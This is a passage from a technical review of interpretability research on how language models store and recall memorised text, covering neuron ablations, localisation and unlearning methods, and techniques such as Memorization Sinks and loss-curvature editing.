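The evidence most comparable to the 2019 experiment comes from another LSTM. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, trained a two-layer model with 200 hidden units per layer on 227 million words of Wikipedia. For each word the model had to predict, they took the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each unit in the top layer. They measured how concentrated it is with

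$$\chi(v) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert_2}{\lVert v \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}{\sum_i |v_i|}$$

With two units, a gradient of (1, 0) scores 1, because only one unit matters. A gradient of (1, 1) scores √2/2, or about 0.71, and (3, 1) scores 0.79. With 200 units, the lowest possible score is about 0.07.

The gradients for frequent words were more concentrated than those for rarer ones, and the difference grew over the 50 passes through the training text. By this measure, predictions of frequent words depend more on a few units than predictions of rarer words do.

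Saphra and Lopez ruled out the simplest explanation, that the model is more certain of frequent words and so has smaller gradients for most units, because the total size of the gradient hardly varied with word frequency. They suggest instead that a few specialised neurons may handle common words, or that common words depend mostly on the last few words of context and so involve less of the network. Outlier dimensions might be part of the answer too. For the score calculation alone, the gradient is

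$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_j p_j W_j - W_k$$

where $W_k$ is the list of output weights for the correct word and the sum is the average of all words' weights, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If frequent words differ from this average mainly in a few large weights, their gradients will be concentrated. Nobody seems to have checked whether this was so in the 2019 LSTMs.

However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a unit, while setting the unit to zero can be a large change. Saphra and Lopez also dropped every sentence containing a word with fewer than 100 occurrences, so their rarer words are only moderately rare. So are Song and Shmatikov's, because their vocabulary was limited to 5,000 words. Both results could be correct if the model relies on a few units to predict frequent words but scores those words so far above the alternatives that losing some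 of the units seldom changes the prediction.

Tentative evidence from transformers suggests that rare tokens share units with other tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analyses GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the first-layer features that responded to a single token, 66.5% belonged to tokens with frequency ranks between 1,000 and 10,000, 27.8% to rarer tokens and 5.7% to more frequent ones. The researchers suggest that rare tokens must share capacity, whereas the most frequent ones depend too much on context to have a feature of their own.

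The groups differ in size, with about 40,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens ranked beyond 10,000. Per token, the middle group has about 11 times as many single-token features as the rare group, but only 1.3 times as many as the top 1,000 tokens. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that rare tokens lack features of their own than that the most frequent tokens do. Features are combinations of units, so this is only indirect evidence about single neurons.

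### Grammatical rules that depend on a few units

Even if rare words depended on fewer units, this would not prove memorisation, because general rules can depend on just as few.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, showed this for subject–verb agreement. Their model had two layers of 650 units and had learned from Wikipedia. They zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Two units stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular subjects:

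| Example | Intact model | Plural unit zeroed | Singular unit zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets the guy" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "the boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| "the boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

*"Little change" means a fall of less than ten points. Guessing would give 50%.*

The generated sentences combine nouns, verbs and prepositions from short lists, so the model is very unlikely to have relied on memorising them. It applied a general rule, and for the harder sentences that rule depended on one of the model's 1,300 units. Randomly ablating 10% of the units would usually miss that one.

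Lakretz and colleagues also found a third unit that is active from the subject until the verb. Its connections to the two number units make them hold their current value and ignore new input, so the number of "cars" does not overwrite the number of "boy". When the verb closely follows the subject, the model can do without the two number units because others carry the same information. Ten of these track the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten harmed performance on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. The model can therefore rely on a single unit to apply a rule in some sentences, even though a dozen interchangeable units support the same rule in others.

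Large transformers contain similar groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for them without deciding in advance what to look for. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to pick the five most influential MLP neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than chance and divided the resulting graph into groups. They then tested each group on new prompts, first by zeroing it and then by zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

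One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six changed the predictions a great deal, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original output, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The researchers also kept these six and four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 in those layers. The median divergence was then only 0.053. Nine other neurons detect the plural ending "-s", and another nine choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Without the "is" and "are" neurons, the model continued "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is".

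The neurons in the "an" group can substitute for one another. In tests that kept only the group and the same four extra neurons, removing any one of the six made almost no difference. The case for rare-token neurons rests on ablating neurons one at a time, a method that would have given each of these six a low score. The absence of a standout group for common tokens therefore doesn't show that predicting those tokens depends on many neurons.

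Small groups of neurons also support fixed phrases. Six neurons promote "each" where "each other" would fit, but not in other contexts. Such common phrases account for 42.3% of the groups that the researchers classified, and grammar for 2.9%. Fewer than ten neurons can support a fixed phrase, which one might reasonably call memorised, or an agreement rule, which one might call general.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that models use small, dedicated groups of neurons for computations that come up often and need an exact answer, because this reduces interference from other computations. If so, frequent patterns would depend on the fewest neurons. They have not tested the idea, and they note that their search finds frequent behaviours more easily. The groups they found also explain only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group could explain the contribution of at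 least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups.

Broader grammatical distinctions seem to involve many more neurons. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers disabled 5,228 neurons that they had linked to parts of speech, about 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer transformer. This changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when they instead disabled random neurons, matching the number in each layer.

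### The same task with rare and frequent tokens

Most of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that rare and frequent words occur in different contexts and have different functions in a sentence. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the frequency of the tokens. Their prompts consist of random words in which a short sequence appears twice, as in "A B C D … A B C", and the model has to continue with "D". All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, matched for length.

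For each frequency band, the researchers searched five Pythia models for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to do the copying task. They tested connections one by one, removing each connection if replacing its signal with the signal from a scrambled prompt barely changed the output. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer tokens were slightly bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit contained 3.2% of all connections for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most frequent.

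The circuits also contained different connections. To test whether these showed that the model handles rare tokens in its own way, the researchers added the connections found for only one band to those common to all the circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the added connections helped almost equally with tokens of any frequency. About nine in ten of them did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search on new prompts from the same band.

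In another test, they took the internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. To check their methods, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same procedure detected separate mechanisms in those models. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement again found circuits that looked different but were largely interchangeable, although the circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger.

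Bayat Makou and colleagues did not examine individual neurons, so rare-token neurons could still exist inside the MLP layers that these circuits share. Their main task also includes the answer in the prompt, whereas a model reciting a training passage has to produce words that the prompt does not contain. A model might retrieve rare and frequent words from its weights in different ways even if it copies them from the prompt in the same way.

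## Searching for the units behind particular memorised sequences

Several groups have taken passages that a model can reproduce, searched for the units or weights that matter most to each passage, and removed or retrained them. If the search succeeds, removing those components should stop the model from reproducing the passage without affecting its performance on other text.

### Two tests of the search methods

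A search for the units behind a memorised sequence is hard to check, because nobody knows beforehand which units the sequence depends on. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the neurons themselves. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant, which were too recent for the models' training data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the model's MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of these neurons each search method found.

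Their other test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 passages included famous quotations, poems, software licences and contact details. For each passage, they removed the neurons a method had picked and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in the other memorised ones.

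They compared five methods. The cheapest, Activations, ranks a neuron by how active it is on the passage, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Zero-Out removes each neuron in turn and records how much the loss on the passage rises. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as the layer's activations go from zero to their actual values. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on shrinking networks. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number $m_i$ and, without changing the model's weights, trains these numbers to minimise

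$$L(x; m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

$L(x; m)$ is the loss on the passage and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every multiplier towards zero, so a multiplier stays high only if its neuron is needed to predict the passage. Hard Concrete uses a different penalty, which pushes each multiplier close to either zero or one, because the final test either removes a neuron or keeps it.

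| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.11 |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 57.8 | 6.4 | 0.17 |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | 46.1 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 40.8 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| Activations | 7.5% | 29.5 | 4.7 | 0.16 |
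| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

*Results for GPT-2 XL. In the planting test, 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and each method picked 0.1%. In the deletion test, each method picked 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.*

All five methods did far better than chance. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did best because they evaluate many neurons together. Zero-Out can miss neurons that substitute for one another, because it removes them one at a time.

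In GPT-2 XL, 0.5% of the neurons is 32 in each of 47 layers, or about 1,500 in all. Removing that many at random lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while removing the ones the memorised sequence depended on lowered it by more than 57 points. As in the image classifiers, a small random ablation would not have revealed this dependence.

However, the neurons found for one passage also affected others. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons identified with Hard Concrete for a passage lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on that passage and by 14.7 points on the other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, the overlap was greatest between related texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address lowered accuracy on other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in the same way. Either the method is imprecise, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues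 found web pages that quote several of these works together, so the model may have learned some of them together.

They also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over all these layers with removing 300 from a single layer. The spread-out removal damaged the passage more than removal from any single layer except the lowest. Removing neurons from the lowest layer also badly damaged the other memorised passages. The comparison suggests that what a model needs for recall is spread over many layers.

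In the planting test, when each method could pick exactly as many neurons as there were planted ones, Hard Concrete found between 46% and 56% of them, depending on the model. So about half of its picks were neurons whose weights had not changed. Some of these will be mistakes, but others may be neurons that the model needs to use the changed weights. Those would count as errors in the planting test even though they would count as successes in the deletion test.

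### An attention head that picks out rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked at all the weights of GPT-Neo 125M, including those in the attention layers. They selected 442 paragraphs that the model continued correctly for 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

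They first compared the gradients of the weights for memorised and non-memorised paragraphs. The gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, as one would expect for text that the model already predicts well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers.

To check whether the weights with the largest gradients mattered, they trained the model to forget memorised paragraphs while keeping its predictions on the others. Training only the top 0.1% of weights for ten steps removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights, and did less damage to predictions on the other paragraphs. Training a random 0.1% did not work. Even with the best choice of weights, it was hard to keep the predictions on the other paragraphs unchanged.

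This is weaker evidence of location than an ablation would be, because Stoehr and colleagues retrained the weights rather than zeroing them. Retraining can give a weight an entirely new function, so, as Chang and colleagues point out, it might suppress a passage that the weights had little to do with producing before.

Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out in the gradients. It attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. In a newsletter advertisement, for instance, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Replacing "email", which came about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 of its 50 tokens.

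Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify each paragraph by a "bag of its rare words", meaning the set of rare words it contains regardless of order. The head would collect information about these words from the prompt, and later layers would use the combination to look up the stored paragraph. None of the words has to be very rare, as long as few other paragraphs contain the same combination. "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" are all ordinary words, but together they greatly narrow down the possible paragraphs.

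The hypothesis fits the finding that passages with unusual openings are more likely to be memorised. But Stoehr and colleagues did not run tests such as shuffling the prompt while keeping its rare words, and they report no ablation of the head. When they swapped activations between original and altered prompts, other components seemed more important. The head also attended to rare tokens in paragraphs in general, so its function isn't specific to memorised ones. Memorised continuations were, on average, harder than others to disrupt by changing a single token, so if the model uses a signature, it can often do without part of it.

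The hypothesis concerns rare words in the prompt, as does Tirumala and colleagues' idea that names and numbers act as identifiers. Song and Shmatikov instead measured how well a model predicts a rare word.

Dentan and colleagues doubt that the head is important for all memorised text. In the attention patterns of larger Pythia models, the lower layers mattered mainly for passages the model could largely guess from the prompt. For passages it recalled, the useful signals came from attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. These signals show which attention patterns distinguish the classes of passage, but not which ones the model needs. Still, many of Stoehr and colleagues' published examples are website code and sign-up notices, which a model might well partly guess.

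### Planting passages during training

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, question whether there are special units for memorised passages. They took Pythia models saved partway through training and continued training them on the original data, once with some new passages added and once without, so that the two resulting models differed almost only in what they had learned from those passages. The researchers chose 100 passages of 256 tokens, all published after the Pile was collected, and also made versions with the tokens in random order.

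Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on a passage once, in a batch of 128, and then continued training for up to 200 steps. At its best, the model could reproduce an average of 12 consecutive tokens from the passage, or five if the passage was scrambled. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which a single passage has even less influence. They conclude that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from a single exposure.

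They also looked at what the fully trained Pythia-6.9B had memorised. About 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once per five million training examples, or about 20 times in the 98 million examples of its training set. They examined the remaining 6% by hand. Just over half followed a template, a fifth were variants of more common texts, and the rest were number sequences, repetitions or combinations of familiar parts. In some cases the model could write the sequence before it had trained on it.

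Other models may need fewer exposures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that large transformers could memorise random binary sequences after seeing them once.

Models that predicted language better also memorised more. After 20 exposures, Pythia-2.8B reproduced longer stretches than Pythia-160M did after 40, and models saved later in training memorised more than earlier ones. Scrambled passages were harder to memorise than the originals in all but one comparison.

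This is compatible with the bag-of-rare-words hypothesis, even though scrambling a passage leaves its rare words in place. The hypothesis is about how a model looks a passage up, not how hard the passage is to store. An ordinary passage takes less storage because general patterns supply part of it. A scrambled passage would therefore be harder to memorise even if its signature were as good as an ordinary passage's.

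### Recall with borrowed states and general weights

To see how recall works, Huang and colleagues intervened as a model reproduced a passage. They replaced its internal state at one layer and one position in the prompt with the state from an unrelated text. If this changed the next token, the original token depended on the replaced state.

Many tokens did not depend on any single state in the prompt. In the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the word "thank" after "perfectly normal" depended on the prompt, but "you" did not, presumably because "thank" was enough to predict it. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation went on. Those that did mostly depended on states in the middle layers, which tend to represent more abstract features than the words themselves.

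Huang and colleagues infer that a model memorises only some of the tokens and predicts the others as it would in any text. That is plausible, but their test would also miss information that is present at two positions in the prompt, because replacing either one alone would change nothing.

In a more direct test, they copied internal states from the version of Pythia-160M that had memorised a passage into the version that had never seen it. About a quarter of the memorised tokens needed no copying, because the second model already predicted them correctly. For the rest, copying the states of the last layer produced the right next token 85% of the time. Whichever layer they copied, the model very rarely produced four memorised tokens in a row. The information needed for a whole passage is therefore not available in one place at the start of the recitation.

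For each MLP or attention layer, they also calculated how much of its contribution to recall came from general ability:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $p$ is how often the model that was not trained on the passage produces the right next token. For $p_{\text{out}}$, it receives the layer's output from the model that memorised the passage. For $p_{\text{in}}$, it receives only the layer's input and processes it with its own weights. For $p_{\text{none}}$, it receives neither. In all three cases, it also receives the states that bypass the layer.

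If the three values are 60% with the output, 50% with the input and 20% with neither, the layer contributes 40 percentage points. The general weights can supply 30 of these, so $R$ is 0.75.

In most layers, $R$ was above 0.5, so weights never trained on the passage could provide more than half of the layer's contribution to recalling it. $R$ fell to about 0.3 in two MLP layers and two attention layers, all in the lower part of the network. These layers probably hold much of the stored information, which agrees with Stoehr and colleagues' finding about gradients. Even there, weights never trained on the passage could provide almost a third of the contribution.

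The model could also memorise passages when Huang and colleagues kept its attention heads fixed during training. Memorising a new passage therefore doesn't require changing the weights that control attention, at least in a model that has already learned a lot of language.

### Why repeated passages fade

*Don't Forget!*, by Eichin and colleagues, examines how memories form and fade during training. It studies Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones, and two control groups of 32 passages that the model had not memorised. Each passage in the first control group had more than five copies in the training data, and each passage in the second had five or fewer.

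Their method divides each change in a passage's loss among the texts that caused it. The effect of training text $z$ on passage $x$ is

$$I = -\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \cdot \lVert u(z) \rVert \cdot \cos(\Phi(x), u(z))$$

where $\Phi(x)$ describes how the loss on the passage responds to each weight, and $u(z)$ describes how training on $z$ moves the weights. The cosine, which they call alignment, shows whether the movement helps. If it is positive, the loss on the passage falls and the memory gets stronger. If it is negative, the memory fades, and if it is zero, training on $z$ leaves the passage alone.

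In a made-up example with lengths of 2 and 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006 and an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.002, so three updates of the second kind would cancel one of the first.

In Pythia-1B, recited passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own training updates, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for the controls. The alignment of recited passages with other training text became negative early in training and kept falling, while for the other groups it stayed around zero. Most of the harm from other text occurred in the four lowest layers. Weight decay, which is routinely used in training to shrink all the weights a little at each step, also weakened the memory of recited passages more than that of recollected ones.

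Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see recited passages repeatedly because training on other text keeps overwriting them. Recollected passages seem to use weights, or combinations of weights, that training on other text hardly changes, so the model needs to see them only a few times.

This is a good explanation of how recollection could happen, but the choice of passages makes the contrast look more informative than it is. A passage with few copies counts as recollected only if the finished model can still reproduce it. Any passage that the model learned and then forgot would have been placed among the controls, so the lack of gradual forgetting in the recollected passages is hardly surprising.

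For recited passages, cause and effect are hard to separate. Training on each copy shifts the weights towards reciting the passage, so other text may shift them back because the model has seen so many copies. Repetition alone can't be the reason, since repeated passages that the model had not memorised showed no such effect. The updates were also simulated from saved checkpoints and an estimate of part of the training procedure's internal state.

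### Zeroing a tiny share of the weights

Eichin and colleagues then ranked the weights by how much they had helped the model learn the 64 memorised passages. They set the highest-ranked weights to zero, excluding the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. With a ranking based on the first 2,000 training steps of Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.02% of the weights stopped the model from reproducing nearly all the passages. With rankings from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough.

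The paper describes these as "top-K%", but its appendix shows that they are fractions, equal to 0.02% and 0.002%, or about 160,000 and 16,000 of the model's roughly 800 million eligible weights. The smaller ablations changed the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. The other models up to 2.8 billion parameters also had a setting that removed the memorised passages but left the controls largely intact.

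The result is striking, but Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they then measured the effect, so it is unclear whether other memorised passages would also disappear. It is also uncertain how many of the 64 the intact models could reproduce. Even with those models, they could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages they sampled, which would be between 6 and 13 of the 64.

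The measure is also strict, because one wrong token among 32 counts as a failure. If an ablation reduced the chance of getting each token right to 95%, the model would reproduce only about 19% of passages (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). General damage is still an unlikely explanation, because models usually predict memorised tokens by a wide margin. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the top token led the runner-up by an average of 8.8 points in memorised passages and 2.0 in other text. Mild general damage should therefore change predictions for ordinary text first.

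In models with up to a billion parameters, removing a single attention head had almost the same effect. After Eichin and colleagues zeroed head 0 in the lowest layer of Pythia-1B, the model reproduced only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones. This did more harm to the control text, raising its loss by about 0.25, or its perplexity by 28%. They found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

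They compare this head with one that Stoehr and colleagues identified in GPT-Neo 125M. Both are near the bottom of the network, but Stoehr and colleagues retrained weights throughout the model and did not show that removing the head they identified prevents recall.

Both ablations affected recited and recollected passages alike, so they provide no evidence that text with few copies depends on more specific units than text with many copies. Because the study did not sort passages by word frequency, it cannot directly test Song and Shmatikov's claim about rare words.

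### Necessary for recall or the place of storage

Eichin and colleagues could stop recall by removing one head or a tiny share of the weights, while Huang and colleagues found no single place that held a passage. These results need not conflict, because the two studies asked different questions. An ablation shows which parts a model needs in order to recall a passage, but the passage may be stored somewhere else.

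A network could have one unit that becomes active when the prompt appears, and 1,000 other units that each supply a little of the passage if that unit is active. Removing the first unit would stop recall completely, while removing any one of the others would make almost no difference. Researchers who removed units one at a time would find the first unit and might conclude that the passage was stored there.

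*AI Engram* (2026) reports an experiment in making Llama-3.2-1B forget a set of answers. Changing only the query and key weights of the attention layers and the gate weights of the MLP layers gave an overall score of 0.819, the same as changing all the types of weights tested. Leaving these weights unchanged reduced the score to 0.238. The researchers conclude that the memory "resides" in them. But query and key weights determine where a head directs its attention, and gate weights determine how strongly MLP units respond, so changing them could block access to answers stored elsewhere.

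For the single head in Pythia-1B, limited storage capacity is an argument against that conclusion. The head has about 2.1 million weights, so at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold about 7.5 million bits. Pythia-1B can reproduce about a million passages, so the head would have roughly seven bits for each. That is enough to choose between about 150 alternatives, but far too little to specify most 32-token continuations. If the head is as necessary for the other passages as it was for the 64 in the sample, most of their content must be stored elsewhere.

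The same argument doesn't work for the 16,000 weights. They could hold about 900 bits for each of the 64 passages, which is more than enough to store every passage in full. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that zeroing the same weights also removes thousands of passages that weren't used to choose those weights.

Other evidence from Eichin and colleagues suggests that access and storage are partly separate. When they added up alignment by type of layer, memorised passages aligned most with their own updates in the MLP layers. Yet most of the individual weights they zeroed were in the attention layers. Both can be true if many MLP weights each contribute a little and a few attention weights contribute a lot. Huang and colleagues' model could memorise passages with its attention heads fixed, which fits this picture. A head that the model needs for recall may have acquired its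 function from ordinary text long before the model saw the passage.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied separately how a model starts reciting a memorised passage and how it continues. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M continued perfectly, and shortened each prompt until the continuation changed. At that point, a single token could determine whether the model recited the passage. They then searched for circuits, containing at most 5% of the model's connections, that accounted for starting or continuing the recitation.

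A circuit that could start a recitation could also continue it, but a circuit found only for continuing could not start one, so starting must require more than continuing does. The circuits that prevented recitation also worked on computer code, emails and general web pages, whereas those that triggered it were more specific to one kind of text. One would expect this if many passages are accessed in the same way but differ in content. However, several of the published examples are short, formulaic biographies of athletes, so Lasy and colleagues may partly have found circuits for filling in a template.

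Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also concluded that memorisation is distributed, but they used a different method. They chose which attention heads to remove using two sets of ordinary text separately, and each text set gave a different set of heads. Removing either set of heads greatly reduced recitation, so they infer that memorisation doesn't depend on one small group of heads. This is reasonable for the models they tested, which had at least 1.5 billion parameters, and it agrees with Eichin and colleagues' failure to find a single essential head in larger models. But both sets contained hundreds of heads and may have overlapped, and removing so many could disrupt access to memorised text as well as its storage.

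If a model can still recite a passage when given a different prompt, the passage must still be in the model. Huang and colleagues tested for this in GPT-Neo 125M after applying methods from Stoehr and colleagues and from Chang and colleagues that were meant to make it forget passages. They tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage, moving the start or end of the prompt or replacing words with similar ones. After they retrained all the weights, or only the few with the largest gradients, the model could recite 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts and 56% from the best altered prompts. Removing neurons worked better, as the average length of correct text rose only from 4 tokens to 14 with shifted prompts and to 11 with similar words, but the model often produced repetitive nonsense instead of the passage.

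The comparison favours the altered prompts, since it takes the best of many attempts and some attempts included up to 20 tokens of the continuation in the prompt. Even so, a model that can reproduce a passage in full still contains the information needed to do so. In those cases, retraining had blocked one way of prompting the model to produce the passage but had not erased the passage from the model.

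## Removing memorised text and what else is lost

If a model stored memorised passages in units that did nothing else, deleting those units would leave its other abilities intact. Trying to remove memorised passages therefore tests how separate memorisation is from those abilities, as long as researchers also measure the side effects.

### Repeated stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues used a transformer with 344 million parameters, trained on 100 repeated texts and 20,000 stories that each appeared once. The repeated texts made up about 39% of the training examples. The researchers located neurons with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, and zeroed a growing share of the neurons in each layer. Their searches worked better on random strings than on ordinary stories.

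With ordinary stories, integrated gradients removed less of the repeated text than it had with random strings, and Hard Concrete did more damage to predictions of unseen stories. The loss on repeated and unseen stories had also fallen together during training, so the model never went through a phase of only memorising.

They give a mathematical reason for this entanglement. In a simple two-layer linear network, training from a suitable starting point finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries in the combined weight table. If general patterns use nine directions in that table and memorising one example requires a change of size 2, putting the whole change in a new direction adds 2² = 4 to the sum. Spreading it over the nine existing directions and one new one adds at most 0.6 under their assumptions, so training will not settle on the solution that stores the example separately.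 The argument assumes that both solutions fit the data and covers only this very simple network.

### Giving each passage its own set of neurons

Ghosal and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, letting repeated passages change only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text change only the rest. This made the model worse at predicting unseen stories, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memorisation neurons then made its predictions worse still, and increasingly so as training went on, because the other neurons had learned to work with them even though the two groups trained on different texts.

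Their own method, Memorization Sinks, extends example-tied dropout to text. In each MLP layer of the small model, 70% of the neurons are shared and always active. The other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons. Each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed 30% of the pool whenever the text appears in training. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, a story uses about 2,870 shared neurons and the same 370 or so sink neurons each time. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

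The shared neurons can also memorise, but the method relies on forgetting, which Eichin and colleagues also observed for recited passages. Between two appearances of a story, training on other texts partly overwrites what the shared neurons have stored about it. A given sink neuron is inactive for about 70% of those texts, so it keeps more of the story. General patterns survive in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them.

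With the pool switched off, the small model predicted unseen stories about as well as it did after ordinary training. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the level in a model that had not memorised them. The method still worked when 10% of the repeated texts' identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were wrong. It failed when each text switched on 70% of the pool, presumably because the sink neurons then changed too often.

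Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens. The training data was mostly web text, plus 5,000 children's stories that appeared repeatedly. Turning off the sink neurons shrank the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories by at least half. The models still predicted unseen stories at least as well as a model that had trained on each story once.

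Halving the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories can still leave a lot of memorisation. If the loss per token were 0.1 on repeated stories and 1.5 on unseen ones, halving the gap would raise the first figure to 0.8. The model would still give the tokens of a repeated story about twice as much probability as those of an unseen one (e^0.7 ≈ 2). The researchers measured only loss and did not test prompts designed to extract a story, so it is unclear how often these models could still recite one.

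The identifiers may be a bigger obstacle in practice. In the larger experiments, each was a hash, a number computed from the document's exact tokens, so changing one token gives the document an unrelated set of sink neurons. Much of the text that large models reproduce from memory, such as licences and website notices, exists in many slightly different versions, and the method would treat each version as a new text.

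### Weights that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied models trained in the ordinary way. They looked for memorisation in directions in weight space, which are combinations of weights that change together, rather than in single neurons. A direction's curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along it.

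For a single memorised passage, some directions have high curvature because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1, lower than that of a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage. Averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorised passages should therefore look flat compared with those used for general patterns.

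To estimate the average curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of MLP weights $W$, they found the main patterns $v_j$ in its inputs, and the patterns $u_i$ in its outputs to which the loss was most sensitive. This splits the table into parts:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of part } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

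Here $C_{ij}$ is the size of each part, $\mu_j$ is the average squared strength of the input pattern, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern. A part scores low if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output rarely affects the loss.

In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-scoring parts, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. Ranking the parts does not require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose the layers. For comparison, they trained a mask that switches off individual weights to make the model forget one set of passages while preserving its predictions on other text.

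| Test | Original model | Low-curvature parts removed | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorised quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia questions | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia questions, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
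| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

*The web passages are not the ones used to train the mask. Lower perplexity is better.*

Removing the low-curvature parts nearly eliminated recitation, but it also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text. In one maths problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before until the final step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

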